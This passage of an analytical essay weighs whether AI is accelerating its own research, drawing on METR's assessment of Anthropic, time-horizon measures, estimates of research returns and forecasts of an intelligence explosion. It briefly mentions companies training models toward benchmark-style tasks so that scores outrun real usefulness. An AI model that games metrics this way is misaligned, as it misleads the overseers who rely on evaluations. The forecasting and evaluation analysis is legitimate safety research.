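The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute the premise that capability turns quickly into economic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate three things that happen at different speeds:

- Methods are general advances, such as a more capable language model.
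- Applications are the products that developers build with those methods.
- Adoption happens when people and organisations use the products and change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades, as electricity's did when factories switched from steam. A company might release a better model within months, but developers who want to sell it to hospitals then have to make it reliable in rare cases, and each hospital has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than people at tasks such as predicting political events, where chance limits how accurate any prediction can be.

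In November 2025 they conceded an important point in a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies soon developed and deployed a system that could do almost everything people can. They still disagree about how likely that is.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster model improvement from wider economic effects, and suggests that more capable AI will remove fewer barriers to adoption than people often assume. The argument from slow adoption is least persuasive for AI research. An AI company trains the model, builds the research tools and employs the people who use them, so it doesn't have to wait for a hospital to adopt the model or a regulator to approve it.

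### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, proposed a different distinction in 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies but almost none of strong recursion, which, as far as he knows, has never happened with any technology.

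Ball discusses a METR finding that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. He suspects that people usually specified those tasks. He adds that AI companies have also bought far more computing power to run the systems that help with research, so part of the speed-up comes from higher spending. He concedes that weak recursion alone could make progress over the next year or so faster than it has ever been, with serious risks in areas such as biology and code-breaking.

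Ball's distinction is about who directs the work, which is separate from whether progress accelerates. Progress can accelerate while people still do some of the work, as in Tadepalli's model, and it can slow after AI has replaced them all. The boundary may also be hard to see. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that if responsibility passes gradually from people to machines, there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

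In the same article, Peter Bentley of University College London calls it "nonsense" to expect AI systems to produce better and better AI by themselves. He accepts that programs have improved through feedback for decades, but argues that to create ever more powerful successors, AI systems would also have to improve their own training and hardware and test themselves exhaustively in the real world. This is a reasonable account of what unlimited improvement would take, but better software can run on existing chips, so AI systems could produce several generations of better AI before they needed new ones.

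*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) bases its scepticism on the finding that no system has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. This is strong evidence against the claim that an explosion has already begun, but much weaker evidence against a future one, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do a significant part of an AI researcher's job.

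### When many premises make a weak case

Some sceptics list everything that has to be true, give each item a probability and multiply, rather than trying to refute any single premise. If the six premises of a full singularity forecast each have a probability of 80 per cent, the probability that all six are true comes to 26 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it comes to less than 5 per cent.

The calculation is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do AI research and a 50 per cent chance that it will transform the economy. Multiplying gives 25 per cent. But an AI that could do research could probably do many other jobs too, so the chance of a transformed economy might be 80 per cent if the first premise is true. The correct answer would be 40 per cent. A critic can also lower the result,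 without any new evidence about AI, by dividing a premise into smaller ones. "AI can do AI research" becomes four premises if we separate proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. At 80 per cent each, these multiply to 41 per cent.

Alternative routes raise the probability. One reader of Harris's summary argued that the inputs to AI progress can partly replace one another. A company short of data could look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more data. The table shows the size of the effect if every route has a 50 per cent chance of working.

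| Structure of the argument | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| One premise, one route | 50% |
| One premise, three independent routes | 88% |
| Six independent premises, one route each | 1.6% |
| Six independent premises, three independent routes each | 45% |
| Six independent premises, three routes each that succeed or fail together | 1.6% |

Extra routes help only if each is enough by itself and they don't all fail for the same reason. Three ways of generating data count as one route if they all need human experts to check the results. Having many algorithms doesn't help a company that can't get chips. Thorstad's point that a single bottleneck can halt the process is therefore strongest for inputs with no substitute.

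The objection works best against the full forecast, which needs all six premises. It does little to weaken the claim that AI will speed up AI research for a few years. It also applies to some forecasts that sound cautious. Anyone who is confident that world output will grow by about 3 per cent a year until 2100 has to assume that neither better software, better chips, automated factories nor anything nobody has thought of yet will speed up growth.

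## Can AI do the work of AI research?

Dean Ball and several other sceptics accept that AI already helps with AI research, but the workforce argument depends on AI doing more than helping. AI could assist researchers, who would still decide what to do and check the results. It could replace them on some tasks, for example by returning finished work when a researcher asks for faster training code. Or it could run the whole process, from choosing a question and designing experiments to judging the results and deciding what to try next. As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that AI assists researchers and good evidence that it can replace them on tasks with a clear measure of success. There is very little evidence that it can run a research programme.

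### Asking people how much AI helps

People who use AI can be badly wrong about how much it helps them, although asking them is the easiest way to measure it. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

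The tools in that trial are long out of date, so it is better evidence about self-reports than about current AI. When METR ran a follow-up in late 2025, it found that programmers were holding back the tasks they most wanted AI for, because random assignment might forbid them to use it (METR, 2026). One programmer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they valued it highly, although people in the first trial had valued it too.

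AI companies report much larger gains. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic claims that its AI system, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopts, and that a typical engineer now contributes eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

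Anthropic's staff gave even higher figures for themselves in informal polls in October 2026, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported for a previous model a few months earlier. The staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

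In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, objecting to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also found that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Staff surveys can therefore mislead in both directions. People may overrate the time they save, and a company may conclude too quickly that little has changed because AI can't yet replace anyone.

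### Why productive researchers may not mean faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten days: four to write code, four to wait for a training run and two to work out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 6.3 days, so the whole project is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it just 1.7 times as fast.

AI also changes which work people do. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now they try far more ideas. This is useful, but the extra ideas are probably less promising, so ten times as many experiments will produce fewer than ten times as many discoveries.

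The same change distorts self-reports of time saved. If AI draws a chart in a minute that would have taken a researcher three hours, she may feel she has saved three hours. But if she would never have spent three hours on it, she has gained only what the chart is worth to her, which may be very little.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speedup through a hypothetical choice. Anthropic could keep its AI systems, or give them up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. If the company had no preference, AI would be speeding up its labour fourfold. This definition is much more demanding than "four times as much code", because it also counts the work that AI does badly. The paper considered a speedup this large very unlikely for Mythos, a Claude model from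 the spring of 2026.

Even a real fourfold increase in research effort would only double the speed of progress if λ in Jones's equation is 0.5. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by measuring whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to do this at any AI company. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November.

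METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). It also held about fifteen interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it didn't test them.

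The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team reached the conclusion Ball discusses, that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. They disagreed among themselves and said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They had not expected such a large acceleration, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power should make it hard to speed up progress that much.

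| Basis of the estimate | Current pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of index scores | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tests are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Developer's document for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

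The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible, although they cover only a few months. The Indian Express reports that these models finished training between July and October 2026. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single large jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

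Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR is confident that training computation did not grow faster than before, which rules out one alternative explanation. But Anthropic hired many people, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

By October 2026, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times its old level, the same share would mean that AI had added less than a quarter to the old pace.

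The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, because nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that doesn't use AI. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. Still, test scores rose faster even though training computation didn't grow faster, and researchers described specific ways in which AI had changed their work. This would be hard to explain if AI made no difference to the pace of research.

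The finding doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself, which depends on the returns to research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident about this.

### Objections to the index

A claim that a score is rising 1.9 times as fast depends on what a point on the scale means. Suppose a model's results rise from 60 to 80 per cent on an easy test in one year, and from 10 to 50 per cent on a hard test in the next. Which year brought more progress depends on how much harder the second test is. Brinsa reports that when METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and excludes the uncertainty about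 how difficulty is distributed.

Chalmers's argument had the same difficulty with scales of intelligence. Here the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean that hardly anything had changed.

The estimated acceleration depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. To use invented figures, if Anthropic's scores now rise by 19 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9 times when the earlier rate was 10 points but about 1.5 times when it was 13. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation, since a company catching up with its rivals will speed up more than the field. It would also fit if Anthropic had used AI in its research better than its rivals did.

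The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the problem with an older example. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. A company that trains its models on problems like those in the tests can raise their scores faster than their usefulness.

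METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The central figure of about two reasonably summarizes this evidence, but the data could also support a much smaller change.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It admits that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

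Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. His argument is plausible, but it means the public is least likely to see the best evidence of acceleration.

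The redacted evidence isn't necessarily stronger than the published evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence is stronger, but METR's own description is more cautious than that.

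Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

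The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared. A company in that position has a commercial reason to appear to be advancing quickly as well as safe, so its own figures need outside checks.

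### Tasks that AI can finish by itself

It is easier to test whether AI can replace a person on a particular task. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the AI takes.

METR timed people on tasks ranging from jobs of a few seconds to research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. An AI system usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This measure puts systems from very different years on one scale, which ordinary tests can't do because a test easy enough for an old model is too easy for a new one.

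A model's horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model, from late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Research usually involves many steps that depend on each other. If a project has ten steps and AI succeeds at each one 80 per cent of the time, it gets through all ten only 11 per cent of the time. A researcher who checks every step can catch the failures and have the AI try again, which is one reason AI can be a very useful assistant long before it can work alone.

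Time horizons have since grown quickly. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, it found much faster growth since 2024. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again reported that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. The lack of a precise figure above 16 hours is therefore not evidence that progress has stopped.

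But a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes a person two working days. METR's Joel Becker explained some of the reasons in a talk summarized by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. An expert who is new to a task takes longer than someone who knows the project well, so a model that matches the newcomer may still perform worse than the regular employee. Many tests also use tidy, self-contained settings that require no coordination with colleagues.

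Passing a test is also easier than producing work that someone can use. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of the tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Later agents are much better, but a test that only checks whether code runs would still not show whether someone could use it.

Anthropic's internal results are impressive on tasks that a computer can score. The company asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task suits AI well, since a program can time every attempt and keep the best. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, because engineers have presumably already removed the obvious inefficiencies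 from the code for real training runs.

Anthropic says that Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. No outsider has audited these figures. Anthropic's most concrete tests have also become too easy. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that these tests no longer captured further improvements, which made it less confident that research had not yet doubled in speed.

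METR has tried to test more of what a researcher does. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it for ten working days on five tasks. One task was to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Another tested the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments, where a program can't simply check the answer. Anthropic reviewed and edited METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

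### Running a whole research project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

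Two projects are a very small sample, and authors who have worked on a question for months may judge an approach that differs from their own too harshly. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the study tests whether agents can produce research that convinces experts in the subject, which most benchmarks don't. The agents could already replace people on the engineering, but that wasn't enough to produce good research.

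Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found no highly significant contribution that AI had made entirely on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, including in some parts of model training. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

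In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If OpenAI is right, its AI can replace people on substantial tasks, though it still works under human direction and people set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

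Anthropic's automation index is meant to measure how much of the whole process AI has taken over. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models as raters, which is a serious weakness. A model may misjudge who made the important decisions in a project, especially if the written record contains far more of the AI's work than of the researchers' conversations.

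Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it can't explain a doubled pace by itself. If it were a share of research time, and Claude did that share instantly while AI gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff described to METR.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the quarter Claude already does. Companies have good reason to automate tasks with clear instructions and quick feedback first, which would leave people to choose what to study and judge whether a surprising result is real. Progress on these tasks could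 be much slower, but it could also be fast, since Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Few tests measure research judgement well enough to give much warning of fast progress.

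## Do the gains outrun diminishing returns?

Full automation by itself raises the amount of research only once, so it doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good inferred from machines that can design machines. If a company replaces 5,000 researchers with AI systems that do the work of 500,000, progress jumps, but each new discovery still takes more work than the last. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on r, the return to research, and on how much more research can be done with better AI.

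### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known measurement of diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the growth rate of a technology with the effective number of researchers working on it, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher's contribution to that growth rate halved roughly every ten years. Research productivity also fell in farming, in medicine and across the US economy.

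These figures imply an r of about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1 that a fully automated loop has to pass to accelerate, so they support the sceptics less than they seem to. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. The paper's figures for the whole US economy give an r of only about 0.3, at which a fully automated loop would have slowed down. Ideas became harder to find in both cases.

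Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That is a weaker claim than r being below 1. The chip figure also doesn't carry over directly to AI. Some of the gains counted as researchers' work may have come from spending on factories and equipment, and denser chips add to research only if the software running on them can do research.

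### Estimating r for software

Software is a closer comparison. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, reviews ways of estimating r and applies them to several kinds of program. Some of the best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers keep detailed records of the changes they test. The estimate of r was about 0.8 for chess and about 1.4 for image recognition, though the second has a wide margin of error. If AI took over all the research and the hardware stayed the same, progress would slow down at 0.8 and speed up at 1.4.

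Eth and Davidson drew on these estimates in 2025 and concluded that r could well be above 1 for AI. Davidson and Houlden then used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

Data on language models show why the range is so wide. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. The lower estimates cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the highest covers the whole process of building a model. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The table gives the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles.

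| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubled each year | r if research effort tripled each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pre-training) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Even a precise figure for the past might not apply once AI does the research. Companies were buying more computing power throughout this period, and some algorithmic improvements only help in larger training runs. If the hardware stopped growing, those improvements would run out. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because their employers kept buying chips, and that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for other methods.

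AI systems doing research may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model faster. People needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the lowest-hanging apples. A forecast based on the human record would have greatly overestimated what more spending on those agents would achieve. However, the agents' results came from a single run, and a better model might find harder improvements.

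### The 15 per cent threshold

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, that the product of r, the response of research effort to AI capability and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency must be above 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and worked as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, according to an estimate from 2024. Staff and experiment compute were each roughly tripling too, so r is about 1.
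2. Models trained with twice as much computation score about 4.5 points higher on the index. The calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In the units of the paper, this factor is 6.5.
3. The product is therefore above 1 if the remaining factor is above 1/6.5, or 0.15. One more point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research effort as the last. Each doubling also makes AI 4.5 points more capable. If each point adds 15 per cent to research productivity, this roughly doubles the research effort, which is just enough to keep the pace constant. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

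Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the period since coding agents appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers any time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well below 15 per cent.

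Several of these inputs are weak, and the errors don't all point the same way:

- The growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. If it were 2.5 times a year, the threshold would rise to 18 per cent. If it were 10 times, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, and the estimate of 9 per cent would already exceed it.
- Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold is higher.
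- The fourfold gain is what staff said about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also came from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.
- Staff productivity isn't the same as research productivity, which also depends on experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour adds only about 3 per cent a point.
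- The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the gain per point started near zero and rose steadily, the latest points would be worth about 17 per cent each.

The last two corrections nearly cancel out. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the latest points are worth twice the average, the figure is about 6 per cent.

Another estimate of the same factor doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. It multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the old one. Older studies imply that this second number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. This also suggests that the loop was still below the threshold, but the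 studies are out of date and used different tasks.

Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and described it as a first draft. They added that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The October polls of Anthropic's staff would raise the estimate, because the gain staff reported had doubled since Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If research productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, the gain per point passed the threshold as long as the two models are less than 4.5 points apart. If labour is only half of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about 2.3 points. But informal polls can't support a conclusion this precise.

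### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and asked how much AI must be helping the researchers. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and didn't see the unredacted version.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. Training computation hadn't been growing any faster, so algorithms had to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with computation still at one, would require three units from algorithms, or three times their earlier rate. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's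 figure for this multiple is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With the same compute, four times as much labour would only double the pace. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, Anthropic would need four to nine times as much effective labour.

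Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human staff keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months, this would take perhaps the equivalent of researchers doing everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

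The arithmetic in the first two steps is sound, but the answer varies greatly across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimate of AI's share that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The table assumes that algorithms and training computation contributed equally to earlier progress.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed if it counts for half of research | Labour needed if it counts for a third |
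|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times | 14 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits the staff's twelvefold one surprisingly well. The plausible range is so wide, though, that the match is only weak evidence for either estimate.

Her allowance for diminishing returns looks too small if r is 1, as in the September calibration. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year. To improve algorithms at twice that pace for six months, Anthropic would need effective labour to rise from 4 to 12 times its normal level. At three times the old pace, it would have to rise from 9 to 81 times. If r is 2, labour would have to reach about 7 times its normal level after six months in the first case and 27 times in the second. So if AI has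 been doubling Anthropic's overall pace for half a year, either r is well above 1 or AI is adding far more labour than even the company's staff believe. A less dramatic explanation is that AI's contribution is smaller or more recent. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, which supports this explanation.

### A doubled pace below the threshold

A feedback loop well below the threshold can also double the pace of progress. Suppose that extra staff and chips alone would double algorithmic efficiency once a year, and that the three factors in the September condition multiply to 0.5. Each doubling then makes AI better at research, which brings another half a doubling. That half brings a quarter, the quarter brings an eighth, and the total approaches two doublings a year. Progress then holds steady at that pace. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, progress would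 gradually slow.

In general, the pace settles at 1/(1 − P) times its old level, where P is the product of the three factors. Algorithms would improve three times as fast if P were only about 0.67. The estimate of 9 per cent a point puts P a little under 0.6, which would eventually make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast, within Cotra's range of two to three times. Her inference is therefore consistent with the September calibration, even though she seems to describe the start of an explosion and the calibration seems to be a reason not to expect one.

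The pace may also have doubled for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop. Robin Hanson mentions several in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, including a one-time jump, companies aiming for the metrics, and a shift of training computation towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving a score. That shift could raise test scores for a while even if total computation grew no faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, answers that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. A year of faster progress makes a single lucky breakthrough an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shift in training methods that companies are still working through.

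### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra then argues that better AI will speed up researchers more and more, and that if this compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. The doubled pace alone can't support that date, which also depends on how the pace responds to further progress. The table starts at twice the old pace and compares three possibilities. In the first, the pace never changes again. In the second, each further two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, adds the same amount to the pace. In the third, it doubles the pace.

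| Time from now | Steady pace | Pace rises from 2 to 3, then 4, then 5 | Pace rises from 2 to 4, then 8, then 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 years of progress | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 12 months | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 17 months | 2.8 years | 4.1 years | 11.6 years |

The last column reaches infinity a few days later. After six months, it is only a fifth ahead of the steady pace, a gap too small for METR's methods to detect reliably. Even in this column, the first year brings only 3.4 years of progress, so superintelligence arrives within a year only if the feedback is stronger than this or superintelligence is no more than about three and a half years away at the old pace. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends as much on how far away superintelligence is as on the acceleration.

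METR's scores fit the last column no better than the others. Rodriguez describes a trend line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, which a single change of pace would also produce. METR did see signs of a further rise in some growth rates. According to Zvi's long extract, it also observed no strong diminishing returns and saw a significant risk of further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether METR estimated anything like r.

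Forecasters who accept the doubled pace still disagree about what it will lead to. Lifland and colleagues now all expect an AI system in 2027 that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who worked on the 2024 estimates of r, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance above 50 per cent.

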